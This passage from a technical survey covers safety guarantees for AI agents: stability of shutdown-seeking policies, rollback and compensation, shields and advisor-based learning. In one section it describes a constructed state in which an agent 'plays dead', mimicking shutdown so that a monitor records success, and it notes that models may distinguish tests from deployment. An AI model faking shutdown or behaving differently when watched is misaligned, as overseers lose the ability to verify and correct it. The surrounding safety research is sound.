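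### Whether safety survives a small change

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves that, in some cases but not others, a policy that is safe in one MDP is also safe in a similar one. In the paper, safe states are ones the agent can't leave, such as being shut down.

For a fixed policy, they prove that a small enough change to the system can lower the probability of reaching a safe state only at a limited rate. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix restricted to the unsafe states that can still reach safety. It is close to 1 when the system tends to stay among those states for a long time. The probability falls by less than

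(1/(1 − λ)) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) · (number of safe states)

times the size of the change.

In the earlier server example, a retry works with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. If the agent always retries, λ is 0.9 and the factor is 10 × 11 = 110. Suppose an update gives each retry a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the server. The size of this change is 0.0002, because one probability rises by 0.0001 and another falls by 0.0001. The bound therefore allows the probability of recovery to fall by up to 0.022. It actually falls by about 0.001, from 1 to 0.999, so recovery is still very likely but no longer almost sure.

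The probability of eventual recovery can also jump upwards, from 0 to 1, if an unrecoverable state with no other exit gains a one-in-a-billion chance per step of returning to safety. Smoothing makes this kind of change. The theorem doesn't protect an operator who starts from the smoothed chain, because it covers only changes too small to remove the rare transitions on which recovery depends. Without a p_min, the operator doesn't know how small a change must be for the theorem to apply.

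To apply the theorem to a language model, Gunter and colleagues represent each state partly by an embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to encode its input. The size of a change then includes how far the embeddings move, multiplied by the number of states and by a limit on how fast the model's output can change. They acknowledge that the resulting bounds may be too weak to be useful. They expect a more capable model to be better at telling tests from real use, which would move the embeddings further apart.

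Another of their theorems covers agents that act almost optimally for a known reward. Suppose that every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state within N steps on average. Then, in a sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches one within N + 1 steps on average, provided that no unsafe state is too similar to a safe one.

This condition is necessary. Gunter and colleagues construct a state in which the agent "plays dead". The state looks almost like shutdown, but the agent can leave it with a small probability at each step. Adding this state barely changes the MDP by their measure of distance, yet near-optimal policies now go there and never reach a safe state. A monitor whose predicates can't distinguish the two states would record a successful shutdown.

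### Predictions with a deadline

Predictions over a fixed number of steps are much less sensitive to errors in the fitted chain. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the chain's probability for any set of next states is off by at most η. We can then simulate the agent and the chain together so that, if they have matched so far, they differ at the next step with probability at most η. The probability that they differ at any point in d steps is therefore at most d · η, which also bounds the error in the chain's estimate of success within d steps. With η = 0.001 and a deadline of 50 steps, the error is at most 0.05. The bound holds even if the agent's behavior depends on its earlier history, as long as the chain's error at each step stays within η.

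In the example with five stuck runs, the smoothed chain gives a stuck agent a 66% chance of eventual success, but only about a 4% chance of success within ten steps. The true probability is zero in both cases, so the ten-step estimate misleads an operator much less.

That may be all the operator needs to know. An on-call engineer needs the agent to fix the server in the next few minutes, and success after a week is of no use. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way of enforcing safety, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. The review gave the evidence for seven of its nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, because each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

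For a fixed deadline and starting point, an operator can count how many test runs succeed in time, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses this count as its baseline. A fitted chain becomes useful when the operator wants an estimate mid-run. In one example from *ProbGuard*, a robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The robot's probability of staying safe, estimated from the chain, is 0.86. This is below the threshold of 0.9, so the robot receives a warning while it can still turn the stove off.

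## Resets, rollback and shields

Engineers can change the MDP itself, and adding one reliable reset action can remove most of the difficulties described so far.

Suppose that a reset reaches the safe region with probability at least r from every state, whatever has happened before. An agent that repeats the reset until the server recovers fails k times in a row with probability at most (1 − r)ᵏ. It therefore recovers the server with probability 1, and the average number of attempts is at most

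1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + ⋯ = 1/r.

With r = 0.8, this is 1.25 attempts. The agent needs no memory and doesn't have to know which fault the server has. In the prime-loop system, it could reset instead of counting to 210. The argument also holds for infinitely many states, because the same r applies to all of them.

The agent has to check whether each reset worked. If it resets ten times without checking, the server has almost certainly been healthy at some point, but the probability that it is healthy after the last reset is only about 0.8.

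The calculation has four premises:

- The reset works from every state. A reset program that runs on the server itself can't start if the server has crashed.
- Failed attempts do no harm. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 but destroys the data with probability 0.01, the agent recovers the server with probability 0.8/0.81, or about 0.988, however often it is willing to try.
- Something triggers the reset. If a language-model agent resets with probability 0.05 at each step and otherwise does nothing, recovery takes 25 steps on average. If it never recognises a certain fault, it never recovers from that fault. A timer in the scaffold that resets the server unless a health check passes removes this dependence on the model.
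- The restored state is really safe. A backup made after an attacker got in also restores the attacker's access.

The last two premises often fail for language-model agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the failure appeared after another two thirds of the run. A system that kept only recent snapshots would have had none from before the mistake. In 68 runs, the agents received evidence of the mistake or had it in their logs before the failure, but they acted on it in only seven of those runs.

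Restoring the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. These are the annotating model's judgements, and nobody tested them by rerunning the agents.

### What a snapshot leaves out

A snapshot can restore an agent's files and context, but it can't unsend a message, take back a payment or reverse what other people have done since. Restoring only part of the system can create a state that never existed. If an agent pays an invoice and then returns to a snapshot from before the payment, its files show the invoice as unpaid while the bank's records show the payment, so the agent may pay again.

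Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's context would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name. None of the 95 annotated runs changed a shared or third-party system, so the figure of 35 comes from cases that were unusually easy to undo.

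Rollback can also restore too much or too little. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects public reports of recovery features in use. In one, a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit but lost their own unsaved changes to the project's history. In another, a revert in the coding agent Kilo Code undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

### Repairing effects outside the snapshot

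Compensation adds a new action that offsets an earlier one. In the saga pattern, which comes from database research, every step of a task has a compensating action. If an agent books a flight and then can't book a hotel, it cancels the flight. This usually doesn't restore the original state, because the airline may keep a fee and the traveller may have already read the confirmation. The modeller therefore has to decide whether "booked and cancelled" belongs in the safe region. Compensation can also fail. If a task needs five compensating actions and each independently works 99% of the time, all five work on the first try with probability 0.951.

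Reconciliation compares the agent's records with those of the outside service. It matters most after a timeout, when the agent doesn't know whether its payment went through. The belief support is then {paid, unpaid}. Neither paying again nor doing nothing is right in both states, so no policy is certain to succeed unless the agent can query the bank. This query serves the same purpose as the disk scan on the slow server.

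Idempotent retries make the question unnecessary. The agent attaches a unique key to each request, and the service carries out at most one request per key. Repeating a request is then harmless, as the reset argument assumes. But Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that a language model writes the request anew each time. If the scaffold derives the key from the text, "invoice 17" and "Invoice no. 17" get different keys, and the service pays twice. The scaffold should assign a key to the intended payment before the model writes the request, and store that key outside the snapshot so that a restore doesn't erase it.

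The same precaution applies to permissions. *Always-On Agents* notes that restoring a checkpoint can bring back an authorisation the agent has already used up. The paper recommends recording irreversible effects and replaying the recorded result after a restore, so that the agent learns what happened without sending the request again.

Some actions have effects that cannot be remedied. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying these actions before an agent can take them and controlling them more strictly. It also treats rollback as a procedure that needs its own tests, covering tool versions and the format of stored memories as well as the old prompt.

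Few agents in use have most of these mechanisms. Hapuarachchi examined 38 coding agents and agent runtimes and found none that offered compensation for an agent's actions in outside systems, although researchers had evaluated it on benchmarks in three prototypes.

### How well rollback works

*Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of 435 works on persistent agents included any form of rollback. The count covers works that revert a stored fact, compensate for a half-finished task or undo an effect in the outside world, and the last is the rarest. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after the agent's state was corrupted, or what resources it required.

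Systems published later in 2026 do report success rates. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files in a single checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

The main test used 82 engineering tasks and GPT-5.4. After each submission, a checking program reported the first failed requirement to the agent, and a run ended after five consecutive failures on the same requirement. The table shows the results of removing parts of the system.

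| What a rewind does | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewind available | 62.2% |
| Restores files and context, adds notes | 87.8% |
| Restores files, adds notes, keeps the current context | 65.9% |
| Restores files and context, adds no notes | 51.2% |
| Restores context, adds notes, keeps the current files | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewind. An agent whose context is rewound but whose files are not has false beliefs about those files. The theory also suggests why rewinding without notes did poorly. Restoring both files and context returns the system to an earlier pair (s, m), from which the chance of success is the same as before. Because the experiments used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, the restored agent tends to repeat its mistake. A note changes m enough to prevent this.

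In one task, an agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately damaged test files that it had to preserve. An agent without rewind couldn't recreate their exact contents. One that restarted recovered the files but lost its finished repairs, and failed in 26 attempts. The agent with rewind went back to the step before the mistake and completed the task.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each one with and without rewind. The agents recovered in 30% of runs with rewind and 8% without. The system restores only the files in the agent's workspace, and it relies on the checking program to show that a run has stalled.

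An agent in ordinary use may have no such program. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao et al., 2026) uses a language model to review the run whenever the agent asks for help or a certain number of steps has passed. The more doubtful the reviewer is, the sooner the next review comes. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint without the obstacle, to keep as much progress as possible.

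The system keeps general lessons but drops claims about the abandoned state. For example, "The key is in the kitchen drawer" may still be true after a rollback, but "I am holding the key" is not. With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, the full method succeeded in 76.8% of tasks on a set of simulated science experiments. The success rate was 70.5% when the system kept the lessons without rolling back, and 69.4% when it rolled back without keeping them.

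More rollback isn't necessarily better. On the same tasks, an older method rolled back 2.9 times per task and succeeded on 53.5% of tasks, while an agent with no recovery method succeeded on 67.9%. Yu and colleagues' method rolled back 0.9 times per task.

Rollback seems to work best when the fault lies outside the agent's plan. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with deliberately induced tool failures, after which the scaffold returned the agent to the start of the interrupted turn. When failures came late in a task, agents using two versions of this method completed 27 and 29 of 30 goals for each type of failure.

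Reports from real use are much less encouraging. Of the 128 that Hapuarachchi collected, 19 describe a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, while 10 are unclear. Rollback led to a full recovery in one report out of 15, and resuming from a checkpoint in one out of 27. These figures aren't failure rates, because 98 of the reports rest solely on GitHub issues, which people file when something has gone wrong. But the reports do show that the premises of the reset argument fail in practice, in ways the benchmarks don't cover.

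### Keeping a way home

An agent can also avoid getting into states it can't leave. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safe exploration as keeping the ability to return home. Their agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it has a belief β, a probability distribution over the possible MDPs. It explores with a policy πₒ until somebody recalls it at a random time T, and then switches to a return policy πᵣ. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies

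E[Pr(πᵣ reaches s₀ from S_T)] ≥ δ,

where s₀ is the home state, S_T is the state at the time of recall, and the average covers the agent's uncertainty about the MDP as well as the chance events in it.

This differs from avoiding a list of bad states, because safety can depend on how often the agent does something. Suppose each trip across a weak bridge has a 1% chance of stranding a robot. With δ = 0.9, the robot may make ten trips, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904, but not eleven. Neither the bridge nor crossing it is safe or unsafe in itself. Moldovan and Abbeel make the same point with a small MDP in which a safe and an unsafe policy begin with the same action.

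The definition also requires a single return policy for all the MDPs the agent considers possible. If the way back is through either an upper door or a lower one, and choosing the wrong door is fatal, knowing that a way back exists doesn't help the agent.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It replaces the uncertain MDP with a single one that has the average transition probabilities, and subtracts a penalty whenever the agent uses an uncertain transition. For an action a in state s, the penalty is the size of

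σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))],

where the sum runs over the next states s′, P is the unknown true probability and p is its average. The algorithm then works in two steps:

1. Find the return policy with the highest penalised probability of getting home from each state.
2. Find the exploration policy that is expected to learn the most while keeping the average of these values, with a further penalty for uncertain moves on the way out, at δ or above.

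The agent takes one step, updates its belief and plans again.

One of the paper's grid worlds shows why the penalty is necessary. A robot can go down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. If it moves east, it can get back unless an unseen square has one particular height out of five. Its true chance of returning is therefore 0.8. In the averaged MDP, each attempt to climb back works with probability 0.8, so a robot that keeps trying seems certain to get home. This is the mistake that a fitted chain makes when it merges expired and revoked access tokens. The penalty for each attempt is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the penalised value v satisfies

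v = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2v,

which gives v = 0.6. The algorithm overestimates the risk, but it never reports more safety than there is.

Moldovan and Abbeel also used real height data to simulate a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend steep slopes but not climb them. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, and how long each step took to plan.

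| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to satisfy the 0.98 requirement only in the averaged MDP did just as badly. When a single mistake can end exploration, caution conflicts with exploration less than one might expect.

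### Blocking actions that leave no way back

In a known MDP whose state the agent can see, the definition with δ = 1 is again a rule about states. The agent must stay among the states from which it can return home with probability 1, which the deletion algorithm for fully observed systems finds. A shield enforces this rule at run time by blocking every action that could lead out of this set, and the agent chooses freely among the rest. ProbGuard's warnings depend on estimated probabilities, but this shield requires knowing only which transitions have nonzero probability.

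For hidden states, Junges and colleagues define a shield that allows only the actions the belief-support controller may take. On the slow server, any agent behind this shield must wait for the scan's alarm before rebuilding the disk.

But a shield doesn't guarantee recovery, because the agent can restart the slow server forever without breaking the rule. Junges and colleagues prove that recovery has probability 1 if the policy is also fair, which roughly means that it never permanently neglects a permitted action. A language model that gives every permitted action at least some fixed positive probability meets this condition.

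The full table of permitted actions can be enormous, so *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) describes a shield that stores only the recoverable belief supports and checks each action when the agent considers it.

Adding a reset can let a shield permit more actions. If the agent has an off-site backup that can always restore the data, losing the data is no longer a dead end, and the shield can permit the rebuild. But a shield, like a certificate, doesn't cover outcomes that the modeller left out.

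### When the agent misreads its state

Belief supports are reliable only if the observation model is correct, and nobody can write down an exact model of the images a camera will produce or of every log message a server might write. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies shields for agents that estimate their state with a neural network.

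They start with an agent that always knows its state. Their shield permits an action if, with the best possible choices afterwards, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps is at most λ. If the agent starts in a safe state and always has a permitted action, it reaches an unsafe state within n steps with probability at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

The risk can build up quickly. With λ = 0.1, the lowest value in the experiments, the bound on the risk over 30 steps is about 0.96. With λ = 0 the bound stays at zero, which is an advantage of shields that permit no risk. Looking further ahead when building the shield doesn't improve the bound.

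A shield can use conformal prediction when the agent may misread its state. The agent's network returns a set of possible states, and is calibrated on labelled examples so that the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α. The shield permits an action only if it would permit that action in every state in the set. The set resembles a belief support, except that it may not contain the true state.

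That exception weakens the guarantee over long runs. If α is 0.05 and the errors are independent, the probability that all the sets over 30 steps contain the true state is only about 0.21. The error rate may not stay at 5% either, because the calibration guarantee covers only images like those in the calibration data, and the shield changes which situations the agent gets into. Scarbro and colleagues therefore leave guarantees for single steps and for whole runs to future work.

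The method was tested on a simulated aircraft that had to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The state was one of 15 combinations of position and heading, and the network estimated it from camera images. Larger prediction sets made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But the states in a large set may have no permitted action in common, and then the aircraft gets stuck. With 95% coverage, the aircraft completed its route more often than with a shield that used a single estimate of the state. With coverage of 99% or more, it completed the route less often than with that shield, because it got stuck too often.

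### Asking an advisor

An agent with no permitted action could ask a person what to do. In delegative reinforcement learning, an agent can let an advisor choose the action at any step, and it learns from those choices which actions are acceptable. In one version, states are safe, dangerous or corrupt. A catastrophe threatens in dangerous states, and the rewards the agent observes become unreliable in corrupt ones. The agent has to get from the dangerous states to the safe ones without passing through the corrupt ones.

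The advisor need not be able to do this alone. Suppose that only submitting the correct 30-digit binary code can avert a catastrophe, that submitting a wrong code causes it immediately, and that it also has a 1 in 24.3 million chance of happening at each step. The advisor types and deletes digits at random. When the correct code is complete, the advisor submits it with probability 0.1 and otherwise deletes a digit. The advisor almost never submits a wrong code. There are about a billion possible codes, so an advisor alone will almost certainly be too late.

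Suppose the agent has a list of ten codes, one of which is right. It can rely on the advisor to recognise the right one. The agent types in a code and lets the advisor take the next step, retyping the last digit whenever the advisor deletes it. If the advisor hasn't submitted the code after 100 turns, the agent tries the next one. The right code would fail this test with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The whole search takes at most about 2,600 steps, and the total risk of failure is below 1 in 5,000.

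The general theorem covers any finite list of environments that contains the real one. Apart from rare slips, the advisor must avoid actions that lead to corruption or permanently give up value, and must choose the best action with at least some fixed probability. The theorem gives a much weaker bound than this calculation. For a code of n digits and a risk of n⁻⁵ per step, it guarantees only that the probability of failure is at most a constant multiple of n^(−1/4).

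The advisor helps the agent avoid corrupt states, but the theorem guarantees nothing once the agent is in one. Recovery then depends on a reset that somebody else can trigger.
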